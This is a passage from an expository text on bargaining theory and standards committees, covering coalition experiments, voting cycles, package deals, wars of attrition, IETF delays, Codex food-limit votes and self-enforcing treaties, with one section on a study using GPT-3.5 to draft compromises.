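The model is right about the general pattern. About 62% of proposals gave a meaningful share (at least 5% of the money) to exactly as many members as the proposer needed, and 85% of first proposals passed. But proposers asked for much less than the model predicts, and their requests barely changed with the cost of delay. Baranski and Morton concluded in their working paper that there was little support for the predicted shares, but in the published version (2021) they describe the outcomes as qualitatively in line with the theory. Both judgements fit the data, because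 the model explains who gets something much better than how much each member gets.

Proposers may request modest shares for themselves partly because they fear retaliation if they share too little. After a proposal failed, members who had disliked their offers tended to punish the proposer in the next round and, to a lesser extent, those who had supported the proposal. The model rules this out by assuming that members ignore the past. Voters in groups of three and five were also less willing to accept the same offer when the proposer kept more, although the evidence for groups of five was weak.

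Another possible reason is that the game is hard to work out. Suppose everyone knows that Alice, Bob and Carol will propose in that order, and Carol would choose Bob as her partner in the last round. Alice would get nothing in the last round, so Bob can win her vote in the second round without offering her anything. Carol would then get nothing in the second round, so Alice can win Carol's vote in the first round the same way and keep the whole prize. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) tested whether this predictability helps the first proposer, and found that it made no difference to their share in three-round games. The paper suggests that proposers who can't tell how far ahead others are thinking will move towards an equal split within a bare majority. That split would give proposers a half in groups of three, a third in groups of five and a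 quarter in groups of seven. In the table, the requests made without discussion are closer to those shares than to the theory's predictions, though they average different kinds of proposals.

Discussion brought the experimental results closer to the model's predictions. According to Marina Agranov's survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), when members of a five-person committee could send private messages before the proposal, they competed for a place in the coalition by announcing how little they would accept. The proposer then chose the members who asked for the least.

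In an experiment that Agranov describes, some five-member committees voted immediately on each proposal, while others let a randomly selected member amend it first. The committees that allowed amendments took longer to agree, gave proposers smaller shares and more often formed coalitions larger than a bare majority. Standards committees usually let members suggest changes, so they are probably more like the second kind.

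The experiments also distinguish a bloc's votes from its bargaining power. If three blocs have 45, 40 and 15 votes, any two can form a majority, so in Baron and Ferejohn's model the smallest is as powerful as the largest. A rival theory, *Gamson's Law*, predicts that partners divide the gains in proportion to the votes they bring. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) compared the two and found that Baron and Ferejohn's model predicted behaviour better. Real coalition governments, however, tend to fit Gamson's Law. Baranski and Morton found that proposers with more votes asked for more even when the extra votes made no difference, and estimated that this habit would take about 21 games to disappear. Few members of a standards committee negotiate the same kind of deal 21 times, so a large delegation may get more than its bargaining power justifies.

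### Adding a second issue

So far the actors have disagreed only about strictness. Suppose they must also decide the standard's scope, meaning the percentage of firms it covers. An actor's loss is now the straight-line distance between a package of strictness and scope and the actor's ideal package. In the table below, 40/50 means a strictness of 40 and a scope of 50.

| Actor | Ideal package | Loss at 40/50 | Loss at 30/70 | Loss at 60/50 |
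|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/50 | 30 | 28 | 50 |
| B | 30/90 | 41 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 40/10 | 40 | 61 | 45 |
| D | 70/90 | 50 | 45 | 41 |
| E | 90/30 | 54 | 72 | 36 |

The package 40/50 is the median on both issues, but A, B and D prefer 30/70 to it. C, D and E prefer 60/50 to 30/70, and A, B and C prefer 40/50 to 60/50. Each package therefore loses to another, in a cycle like the one that may have defeated the 1956 school bill.

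With two issues, there is usually no unbeatable package. One exists only if the ideal packages balance around it, for example if A and E were on exactly opposite sides of C, and B and D were too. A small change in one actor's views would destroy that balance. Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1976) that when no unbeatable package exists, a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other. The final package may even be one that every member likes less than the original. A chair who controls the order of votes could therefore get sincere voters to adopt almost any package.

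Real committees rarely move from one option to another without settling. Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, ran experiments in which members with relatively fixed preferences decided by majority. They compared the results with predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The *core*, the set of options that no majority can beat, predicted the results best. When there was no core, the results were still more predictable than some theorists had suggested. Groups playing for high stakes behaved quite differently from groups playing for low stakes, which is a reason to distrust experiments in which members have little to gain.

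Later experiments weakened the first finding more than the second. McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook, in *Experiments on the Core* (1981), concluded that the existence of a core does not by itself determine what a committee chooses when members can talk freely. Jan Sauermann, in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), repeated two of Fiorina and Plott's arrangements but had each committee make several decisions, and the results moved away from the core over time. As in earlier work, the absence of a core had no noticeable effect on behaviour. Committees therefore seem to rely on something besides the search for an unbeatable option. They may, for instance, look for a compromise that seems fair to everyone, which would explain why they settle on one option even when a majority would prefer another.

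Voting rules can also create stability. If the five actors needed four votes, nothing could replace 40/50, because no other package is better for four of them. This fits Caplin and Nalebuff's 64% threshold, since four out of five is 80%. The committee could also vote on each issue separately, which would lead to 40 on strictness and 50 on scope and keep 30/70 off the ballot. *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* tested another possibility, dividing members between two chambers. The experiment changed who sat in which chamber but kept the number of members and their preferences the same. In theory, only some divisions create a stable choice, and the results largely matched this. ISO's separate tests for participating members and for all voters may have a similar effect.

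### Package deals

A second issue also lets members trade support. Suppose three members, P, Q and R, are considering two clauses. Clause 1 requires a sensor that P sells, and clause 2 requires training that Q sells. With each clause, the member who sells what it requires gains 3 and the other two each lose 1.

| Result | P | Q | R | Total | Total if R loses 3 per clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
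| Neither clause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clause 1 only | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Clause 2 only | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both clauses | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

Each clause fails on its own by two votes to one. If P and Q combine them, each gains 2 and the package passes. The three members' combined gain is also 2, so the trade passes two clauses that were worth adopting. But if R loses 3 on each clause, R loses 6 in all and the three members together lose 2. P and Q still vote for the package, because R's losses don't affect them. Majority support is therefore weak evidence that a package is worth adopting.

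The deal is also fragile. Once clause 1 has passed, P would rather vote against clause 2 and get 3 than keep its promise and get 2. Q should foresee this and refuse to trade unless a single vote covers both clauses. Even then, P and R would both gain from an amendment removing clause 2, so the partners must also prevent amendments or trust each other not to support them. Without such protection, the committee faces another cycle, in which passing both clauses beats passing neither, passing neither beats passing only clause 1, and passing only clause 1 beats passing both.

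R could sometimes stop a harmful package by paying P to oppose it. If R stands to lose 6, it can pay P more than the 2 that P expects to gain from the package and still save money. Q could try to outbid R, but has only 2 to gain. Harmful packages should therefore be harder to pass when members can pay one another freely. Members of standards committees can't openly buy votes, but they can offer other favours, such as support for a different project.

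In an experiment that Agranov describes, Christiansen and colleagues (2014) asked three-person committees to choose a policy on a single line, and gave some committees money to divide as well. The money moved the average policy towards one of the extreme members, as theory had predicted. It also made first proposals much more likely to pass and generally raised the committee's total welfare. These committees could compensate a member directly, which P and Q have no reason to do for R, so the experiment gives some evidence for side payments but less for package deals in general.

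### Machine-generated compromises

Most models of coalition formation take the possible compromises as given, but in practice someone has to write them. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) studied whether an AI language model could write them. They built on a 2021 model by Edith Elkind and colleagues that described how coalitions merge around compromise proposals, but not how to find them.

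In Briman and colleagues' model, every member has an ideal text and starts in a coalition of one. A *mediator* picks a coalition and the one nearest to it, then proposes a compromise between their positions, weighted toward the larger one. In the simplest version, members accept if the compromise is closer to their ideal text than the present text is. Those who accept form a new coalition, and the process ends when a coalition contains a majority.

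The five actors can follow the same steps with numbers in place of texts. If the current rule is 20, the mediator might first unite B and C at 35, then D and E at 80. It next proposes 57.5 to all four. B refuses because 57.5 is further from its ideal point than 20 is, but C, D and E accept and form a majority. If B and C had agreed to move only together, B's refusal would have kept C from accepting. Further proposals to the same two coalitions would then have lowered D and E's position until all four agreed on about 38.

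To apply the model to text, Briman and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write sentences of up to 15 words about how to deal with global warming. These were the ideal texts of 10 to 1,000 simulated members. Another program turned each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings were close together. The mediator used GPT-3.5 to write ten sentences combining the positions of two coalitions, then proposed the one closest to the weighted average of those positions.

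| Mediator's method | Average number of proposals before a majority formed |
|---|---|
| Choose the best of ten combined sentences (three differently worded prompts) | 4.8 to 5.5 |
| Use a single combined sentence | 7.5 |
| Use a random sentence | 41.8 |

Generating several options and choosing between them saved time in the simulation. Larger groups needed more proposals. Some runs produced no majority within 10,000 proposals, but only when members followed fixed rules and needed approval from enough of their coalition to leave it. These failures disappeared when members' decisions included some randomness, so that they occasionally accepted a text slightly worse for them than the current one.

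The simulation is weak evidence about how real groups would respond. No person read the sentences or voted on them. The simulated members judged each sentence by its numerical distance from their ideal text, and the mediator chose sentences by almost the same measure, so it should do well. People may reject a sentence that is numerically close to their own because it omits a word they care about. A safety standard also has many clauses that depend on one another.

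A majority formed this way can also be unstable. C left a compromise of 35, only 5 from its ideal point, for one of 57.5, because members in the model compare each proposal with the present rule and not with what they would give up by leaving their coalition. A, B and C would all prefer 40 to the final result. Briman and colleagues suggest that future work compare proposals with a member's current coalition.

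They also assume that the mediator knows every member's true ideal text. Because the mediator uses averages, members have the same reason to exaggerate as when a committee averages its members' reports. If E claimed an ideal point of 98, the mediator would unite D and E at 84 and then propose 59.5 to B, C, D and E. C would still accept, and E would get a standard 2 points stricter than if it had been honest.

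## Bargaining when any member can block

When a proposal needs every member's vote, the proposer can't replace a member that asks for too much, as it could if it needed only three votes out of five. Each member can therefore hold out for a larger share of the gains from agreement. Bargaining theory predicts the terms members will settle on and, with less confidence, how long they will take to agree.

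### Splitting the gain from a common standard

Suppose B and D, whose ideal points are 30 and 70, can have a common standard only if both consent. Each gets 60 minus the distance between the standard and its ideal point, or 0 if they don't agree. Both would accept any standard from 10 to 90, so requiring both to consent does little to narrow the result.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one outcome in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He set four conditions:

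1. No other outcome would make one actor better off without making the other worse off.
2. Actors in identical positions gain equally.
3. Changing the units of one actor's payoffs doesn't change the result.
4. Ruling out options that the actors would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the result.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. Under this rule, the two actors choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, where each actor's gain is its payoff from the agreement minus what it would get without one. For a standard x between 30 and 70, B gains 90 − x and D gains x − 10. These gains add up to 80, so their product is largest when they are equal. B and D therefore settle at 50 and gain 40 each.

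B may also have an *outside option*, something it can secure without the agreement. If B could get 20 by joining a different group's standard, it would gain only 70 − x from agreeing with D. The two gains are then equal at x = 40.

| Standard | B's payoff | D's payoff | Product of gains, no outside option | Product of gains if B can get 20 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 800 |
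| 40 | 50 | 30 | 1,500 | 900 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 60 | 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 70 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 0 |

B ends up with 50 instead of 40, without ever using the outside option.

This result depends on treating the 20 as what B receives while the two disagree. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky argued in 1986 that an option B can take only by walking away for good affects the outcome only if it is worth more than B would get by staying. B gets 40 at a standard of 50, so D has no reason to believe that B would leave for 20, and the standard stays at 50. B would leave for an option worth 45, so D would concede just enough to keep B, moving the standard to 45. A firm that can sell under another standard during the talks is therefore in a stronger position than one that would first have to abandon them.

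Nash's rule extends to larger groups. A, B and C wanted a standard of 40 in the earlier example, where joining a common standard was worth 50 to each of the five actors. E gains nothing at 40, so the product of the five gains is zero. The product is largest at about 49, so needing E's consent moves the standard about nine points towards E.

In 1982, Rubinstein modelled the offers themselves, which Nash had not done. In his model, two bargainers take turns making proposals and lose something with every round of delay. If B and D value a payoff one round later at 90% of its present worth, B will propose about 48 if it goes first, and D will propose about 52 if D goes first. The more patient they are, the closer both proposals come to Nash's 50. The other side accepts the first offer, because both sides can work out in advance what would follow a refusal.

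Real committees are much slower. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites a 1991 report from the IEC, the electrical standards body, that put the average development time for its standards at 87 months.

### Waiting for the other side to give way

Rubinstein's bargainers can offer any compromise between their positions, but two firms with rival designs may have no workable design in between. Standards bodies also discourage firms from paying each other to agree. According to Farrell and Simcoe, such payments could break competition law and tempt firms to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them. Each firm can then only argue for its own design until one of them gives up, which economists call a *war of attrition*. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner were the first to model standards committees this way, in *Coordination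 Through Committees and Markets* (1988).

The simplest version has two firms. The one whose design becomes the standard gets W and the other gets L. Until one gives way, delay costs each firm c per period, perhaps in travel, staff time and lost sales. Both would rather lose than never agree. As in the game between the two regulators, each side wants the other to give way, and if nothing distinguishes them, the natural equilibrium is for each to give way at random.

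Each firm must concede at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between giving up now and waiting a little longer. Waiting costs c per period and gains a firm an extra W − L if its rival concedes, so the firm is indifferent when its rival concedes at a rate of c/(W − L) per period. Because either firm can end the dispute by conceding, it ends at twice that rate, after an average of (W − L)/(2c) periods.

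| With c = 1 | W = 10, L = 6 | W = 12, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 2 periods | 4 periods |
| Chance that the dispute lasts more than 4 periods | 14% | 37% |
| Each firm's expected payoff after waiting costs | 6 | 4 |
| Each firm's expected payoff from an immediate coin toss | 8 | 8 |

The two designs are worth 16 in total to the firms in both cases. Moving 2 from the loser to the winner doubles the delay. It also leaves both firms worse off on average, because the losses from waiting cancel the whole advantage of winning, and each firm's expected payoff is only what it would get by conceding at once. Both firms would prefer a coin toss if they could commit to it.

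A committee may still be better than no committee. Farrell and Saloner compare it with a market in which each firm can adopt a design and hope the other follows. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even when speed matters. It does better still if members can also act alone while the talks continue.

### When delay selects the better proposal

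A coin toss is as likely to pick the worse design as the better one. Farrell and Simcoe therefore ask whether a long dispute produces a better standard. In their model, each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. Once the firms agree, the winner gets W times the quality of the chosen proposal and the loser gets L times that quality.

The firm with the better proposal holds out longer because winning is worth more to it, while its payoff from conceding depends on the rival's quality, not its own. The better proposal therefore always wins, but the wait is longer when W is large compared with L. If W and L were equal, both firms would want the better proposal to win, and the weaker firm would concede immediately.

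The value of this selection depends on how much the firms care about winning. If the quality of each proposal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the model gives the averages below, in which a standard is worth less the later it arrives.

| How the committee decides | W = 10, L = 6 | W = 12, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at once | 50 | 50 |
| One firm gives way, however long it takes | 57 | 46 |
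| Coin toss if neither has given way by the best deadline | 59 | 55 |
| Better proposal chosen at once (impossible without knowing the qualities) | 67 | 67 |

When W is 10 and L is 6, a dispute with no time limit is better than an immediate coin toss, but when W is 12 and L is 4, it is worse. In both cases, a deadline is better than either option, because the weakest proposals drop out early and further waiting mostly separates good proposals from slightly better ones. If the firms discount future payoffs by 10% a year, the best deadline is about 16 months in the first case and 10 months in the second. So a chair should set a shorter deadline when the members have more at stake, even though they are then less ready to agree.

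Farrell and Simcoe doubt that a standards body could openly toss a coin, because members might refuse to accept the result and firms might start submitting poor proposals for a chance of winning. They suggest giving the deciding vote to a neutral participant, who need not know which proposal is better. Another remedy is to narrow the gap between the winner's payoff, W, and the loser's, L, for instance by limiting what the winner can charge for its patents.

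To reach their result, they assume that firms differ only in the quality of their proposals, but they accept that large firms often need a common standard less than small ones do and can therefore wait longer with a worse design. A safety committee has a further reason not to take a member's willingness to wait as a sign of a good proposal, because the member that can wait longest may be the one that profits from having no rule.

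### Why members fight harder over lasting agreements

James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a standard that will be in force for decades is worth bargaining over for longer. In his model, two states first choose between two possible treaties in a war of attrition, then decide repeatedly whether to obey the chosen treaty. In the second stage, each can gain by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

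Earlier theorists had emphasised that states are more likely to keep an agreement if they care about the future, since cheating today would cost them later cooperation. Fearon accepts this but points out that such states also have more to gain by holding out for the better treaty. Let d be the yearly advantage of getting one's preferred treaty, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs to the two states of having no treaty, and r the rate at which they discount the future. He scales the payoffs so that the benefits of a treaty add up to 1 a year. If the states don't agree immediately, the average delay is:

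d / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d))

In one of Fearon's examples, d is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10%. The average delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. With a discount rate of 5%, the average delay would be two years and that chance would fall to 39%.

The expected life of the agreement has a similar effect. Suppose a firm would gain 1 a year from having its own design adopted over its rival's, and each firm loses 1 for each year of delay. Ignoring discounting, if the standard will last four years after adoption, W − L is 4 and the average delay is two years. If it will last ten years, the average delay is five. A fixed review date can therefore bring agreement forward. But a standard that expires too soon gives members less reason to comply, because they have little future cooperation to lose.

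Fearon's model also suggests that quick agreement can be a bad sign. If members expect everyone to ignore a standard, they have no reason to fight over its terms and may readily sign something vague. Researchers who study only serious negotiations tend to miss such cases and may underestimate how often the fear of cheating prevents useful agreements.

In the simplest war-of-attrition models, where each side knows the other's costs, the side that suffers more from delay oddly tends to win, because waiting is worthwhile for that side only if its rival concedes at a faster rate. Fearon avoids this result in a second version of his model, where each state knows only its own costs. The state that suffers less from delay then holds out longer and gets its preferred treaty, and the delay reveals which state that is. Disputes still last longer when states care more about the future.

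Fearon's main prediction is less secure if the states can choose from many compromises. As in Rubinstein's model, they should then agree at once if they know each other's payoffs. If they don't, some models predict that patience speeds up agreement and others that it slows it down. Fearon replies that leaders often find it hard to produce new offers, because ministries and interest groups at home must approve each one. He supports the argument with case studies, including research on the 1978 Bonn economic summit that found little sign that fear of cheating had held up the talks. Such cases suggest that disputes over terms are a serious obstacle in their own right, but they don't test whether longer-lasting agreements take longer to reach.

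### Delays in internet standards

The best statistical evidence on what slows a consensus body comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards computers use to communicate. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied proposals submitted to IETF committees from 1993 to 2003. The IETF began as a small group of mostly academic and government researchers. People from private-sector organisations made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. In one committee, Microsoft and AOL submitted rival proposals for instant messaging while they were competing for that market.

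In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a proposal and can improve it while the talks continue, so some delay is useful. In each period, the member with the best proposal offers it to the others, along with concessions such as technical changes or cheaper patent licences. Everyone must accept. If the members who receive a concession gain as much as the member who makes it loses, the committee stops searching when it is best for the members as a group.

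The search goes on too long only if members care whose proposal wins and the recipient of a concession gains less than the giver loses. Suppose a sponsor would concede at most 6 to have its proposal adopted, and its only rival would accept the proposal in return for a gain of 5. The two can agree if concessions keep their full value. But if the rival gains only half of what the sponsor gives up, the sponsor would have to give up 10, so the dispute continues.

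To test the model, Simcoe needed to separate conflict from other causes of delay, since commercial committees might also be slower because they handle more complicated technology. He compared two kinds of document that the IETF publishes. Standards carry its endorsement, while "nonstandards" only provide information or describe experiments. Both go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, but firms have little reason to fight over nonstandards, which nobody has to follow. If commercial participation slows standards much more than nonstandards, conflict is the likely reason.

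Standards took an average of 774 days and nonstandards 595. Simcoe measured commercial participation by the share of organisations on a committee's mailing list that had commercial internet addresses, which he calls the "suit-to-beard ratio". Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard, relative to nonstandards. Private-sector participation grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight more months for a typical standard. The estimate changes with the method:

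| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| All published standards and nonstandards | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only standards and nonstandards with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Documents from the same committee | 5.4 | 162 |
| Allowing for documents that changed from one kind to the other | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, with no control group | 4.2 | 126 |

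All five estimates agree on the direction of the effect, but they range from about four months to a year. The control group also has a weakness, because authors can publish a bitterly disputed standard as a nonstandard instead. One proposal went through 48 revisions as an intended standard before the IETF published it for information only. Simcoe suggests that such switches make his main estimate too low, which would explain why the method that accounts for them gives a higher one.

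The evidence on concessions is less firm. The gap between standards and nonstandards was about five months longer for proposals with academic or non-profit authors. Simcoe argues that these authors have less to trade, because they usually work on only one or two standards and can't offer a large firm a patent licence or support in another committee. But when he compared documents from the same committee, the difference fell to about three months and was no longer statistically significant. Academics may also care less about the deadlines that push firms to compromise.

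Firms that sell networking equipment usually need some common internet standard, even if it is a rival's, but on many safety committees a member may like the fallback best. Under the present rule of 20, A loses nothing while the others wait for it to accept a stricter standard. Delay puts pressure only on the members who want a change, so A never has to give way.

### Agreeing on less

Members who can't overcome a block can still agree on a weaker or incomplete standard. A single reluctant member can keep a consensus text close to the fallback, as A did when E needed all five votes. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes incomplete standards. Some contain "vendor specific options", which each seller may implement differently, and others standardise only the parts members can compromise on.

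Adopting an incomplete standard can be a reasonable way out of a war of attrition. Suppose the two firms could immediately adopt one worth 5 to each, or 10 in total. Either complete standard is worth 16 in total, so the incomplete one loses more than a third of the value. When W is 10 and L is 6, each firm expects 6 from the dispute and will reject the incomplete standard. When W is 12 and L is 4, each expects only 4 and will accept it. Committees with sharper conflicts may therefore produce weaker standards, and a quick decision doesn't always mean the members agreed.

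Allowing options in a standard can also remove its benefit. If B and D adopted a text that allowed any level of strictness from 30 to 70, B could stay at 30 and D at 70. Both could claim to comply, but a product made under B's rule would still fail D's tests.

Farrell and Simcoe discuss other ways to avoid deadlock. A committee can start before firms have committed to particular designs, when less is at stake, but firms that do not yet see a commercial opportunity have little reason to contribute. Rival groups can also work in separate bodies. This suits cases where users want variety, but it can entrench the conflict, as when the backers of the Blu-ray and HD-DVD video formats each set up their own forum.

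### Food limits decided by vote

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a United Nations body that sets international food standards, tries to decide by consensus but can vote by simple majority. Its most contested votes have been about drugs that make farm animals grow faster or leaner. Codex sets *maximum residue limits*, the highest amount of a drug that meat or milk should contain.

One such drug, ractopamine, makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted a limit because they export meat from treated animals. The European Union and China opposed one because they had banned their own farmers from using the drug and did not want to import such meat. According to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*, the exporters stood to gain because an international limit would make the World Trade Organization (WTO) much more likely to rule against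 a country with a stricter rule.

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), which gives the American view, says that Codex's scientific advisers had settled almost all the scientific questions and that the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns. But in 2009 the European Food Safety Authority had strongly criticised the data behind the proposed limits, and China was worried about higher residues in organs, which Chinese consumers often eat.

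Delay mainly hurt the exporters, while the opponents could keep their bans for as long as Codex had no limit. The proposed limit for muscle meat, 10 parts per billion, was already stricter than the American limits of 30 for beef and 50 for pork. Lowering it further would not have satisfied a country that wanted none of the drug in its food. By July 2012, the proposal had been at the last stage before adoption since 2010 according to USDA, or since 2008 according to Food Safety News. Codex was considering a limit for the fifth time, according to the American Association of Swine Veterinarians.

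When another round of discussion changed nobody's position, Ghana asked for a vote and the European Union asked for it to be secret. Members then voted three times:

| Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the votes by secret ballot | 92 | 41 |
| Proceed to a vote on the limits | 68 | 64 |
| Adopt the limits | 69 | 67 |

The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, so one member switching sides would have tied the vote. Many more members had supported holding a secret ballot than voted for either side, and at least 25 of them did not go on to vote against the limits. Fewer than half of the 144 member countries at the meeting voted for the limits, and the result would have fallen short of the two-thirds majority that ISO requires.

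According to USDA, the United States welcomed the result but thought that voting should be a rare exception to consensus. The European Union and eight other countries formally recorded reservations. In October, EU ministers said that adopting standards by slim majorities undermined the standards' credibility and universal acceptance, according to 3tres3 (2012), a pig industry news site.

Codex had been through a similar dispute over growth hormones for cattle. Resources' *Implications of the hormone controversy for international food safety standards* reports that in July 1991 members voted against setting limits for four hormones, although Codex's scientific advisers had found them safe under specified conditions of use. Four years later, members adopted hormone limits in a secret vote of 33 to 29, according to Bevilaqua in *The Codex Alimentarius Commission and its Influence*. Bevilaqua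 includes bovine somatotropin, a hormone that increases milk production, among the drugs covered by that vote, but USDA says that Codex had held the limits for that drug at the final stage since 1995. USDA's account is more likely to be right, because members were still arguing in 2012 about whether to adopt those limits.

The 1995 vote did not persuade the European Union to accept hormone-treated beef. That October, a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits did not bind member countries and that the European ban had been in force since 1988 (Hansard, 1995). Eight years into the ban, EU farm ministers kept it and added stricter controls and penalties. The Independent reports that only Britain argued for allowing the hormones that scientists had found safe. In 1998, the WTO's appeal body ruled that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU still kept the ban,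 and in 1999 the United States responded with tariffs on European goods.

The EU also kept its position on ractopamine after the 2012 vote, and other opponents said they would do the same, according to The Cattle Site's *EU Stands Firm on Ractopamine after Codex Decision* (2012). Taiwan changed its rules later that year to allow beef with residues up to the Codex limit, but it had no vote at Codex, and its government had announced the plan months earlier under American pressure. A narrow victory therefore seems to have mainly provided a stronger legal case against the losers and a ready-made limit for countries with no firm view.

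Consensus would not necessarily have changed more rules. The EU was right that countries are more likely to apply a standard they have accepted, but it would not accept any limit for ractopamine, so the realistic alternative to a narrow vote was no limit. Waiting might have produced a text that everyone supported, but only if new evidence had changed one side's view of the drug.

The 2012 meeting also had to decide whether Codex's scientists should assess zilpaterol, another drug that promotes growth in cattle. USDA reports that the EU and others called this a waste of time, because the EU would block consensus on any limit the scientists proposed. The EU was using its power to block before anyone had proposed a limit. The United States objected to prejudging the result, and Codex put the drug on the list for assessment after a lawyer advised it to follow its usual practice.

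Ten years later, members voted to move the zilpaterol limits forward but, in a separate vote, refused to go straight to the final step (University of Reading, 2022). Codex adopted the limits in 2023, again after a vote (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023). The EU had correctly predicted that members would not reach consensus, but by then its opposition could only delay the limits. Countries that disliked the limits could still leave them out of their own laws.

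## Standards that members can leave

The European Union lost the 2012 Codex vote on ractopamine but kept its ban, because no authority could make it lift the ban. Most international standards likewise depend on states' consent, both to join and to stay. A *self-enforcing agreement* holds without an enforcer because no member gains by leaving (*internal stability*) and no outsider gains by joining (*external stability*). *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces both conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. Like a treaty, a cartel is vulnerable to members leaving, since a firm that leaves can still profit from the high price the others maintain.

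A standard that only makes equipment compatible needs little outside enforcement once everyone uses it. Enforcement becomes a problem when each member has to contribute to a benefit that even those who don't contribute will share.

### Why only three members stay

Suppose N identical actors each choose how much effort to put into safety. Each actor gains b from every unit of effort, whoever makes it. An actor that makes an effort of q loses cq²/2, so each extra unit loses it more than the last. An actor on its own stops at b/c, because any further effort would lose it more than it gains.

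The members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another. With k members, another unit of effort is worth kb to the group, so each member does kb/c. The total effort is then k²b/c from the members and (N − k)b/c from the outsiders, which gives each member:

(b²/c) × (N − k + k²/2)

If one member leaves, it cuts its own effort to b/c. The k − 1 who remain also do slightly less, because they no longer count the leaver's benefit. The leaver gets:

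(b²/c) × (N − k + 1 + (k − 1)² − 1/2)

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the gain from staying:

(b²/2c) × (k − 1)(3 − k)

A member's gain from staying in the agreement is positive when there are two members, zero when there are three and negative when there are more. If an indifferent member stays, three actors will join, whether there are five actors in total or 200. The table shows the payoffs for five identical actors when b and c are both 1. Without an agreement, each gets 4.5.

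| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

All five would gain from an agreement that included everyone, but each would gain more by leaving while the other four stayed.

According to Grabisch and colleagues, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) both found that typically only two or three countries join an environmental treaty unless they have additional incentives. In a 2006 model by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, at most four do. The number depends somewhat on how costs and benefits rise. Barrett also found that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource, even when the countries meet repeatedly and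 can punish one another with punishments they would not rather renegotiate than carry out.

Many real treaties have far more than three members, so the model must be missing something. It might be wrong about how much members try to do or what happens to those who leave.

### Requiring less of each member

In the model, members always do what is best for the group as a whole. Suppose they agree to do only half as much, so that each of k members does kb/2c. Leaving now saves a member less, and the gain from staying becomes:

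(b²/c) × (k − 1 − k²/8)

This is positive for six members and negative for seven, so six can join. Each of the six does 3b/c, as much as each member of the three-member agreement. The weaker rule therefore doubles the membership without reducing each member's effort.

With ten actors, and b and c again equal to 1, the results are:

| Share of the jointly best effort required | Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
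|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | 22 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| 35% | 10 | 3.5 | 35 | 28.9 | – |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| 100%, if someone could enforce it | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

Weakening the rule helps until everyone has joined, but after that it only reduces the members' effort. Even the best self-enforcing agreement in the table produces about a third of the effort that an enforceable one would.

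Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, proved that weaker targets raise participation under fairly general conditions, and Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, developed the idea further. Finus also considered how an existing three-member treaty could move to a weaker target. A small concession would not attract a fourth member. If the members of the ten-actor example cut their target to 79% of the best effort, a four-member treaty would be stable, but each member would get only about 13.6, less than the 15.5 that outsiders already get from the three-member treaty. At 65%, five members can form a stable treaty that gives each about 16, so two outsiders would gain by joining at the same time.

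Spycher and Winkler (2022), in *Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements*, object that countries have no obvious reason to behave as this model assumes. In the model, each country decides selfishly whether to join, but then does its assigned share even though it would gain by doing less. Bargaining might explain why members would make the full joint effort, but not why they would make only half of it. Spycher and Winkler show that a permit market with refunds could give selfish governments a reason to do what the model requires, but few treaties have such a market.

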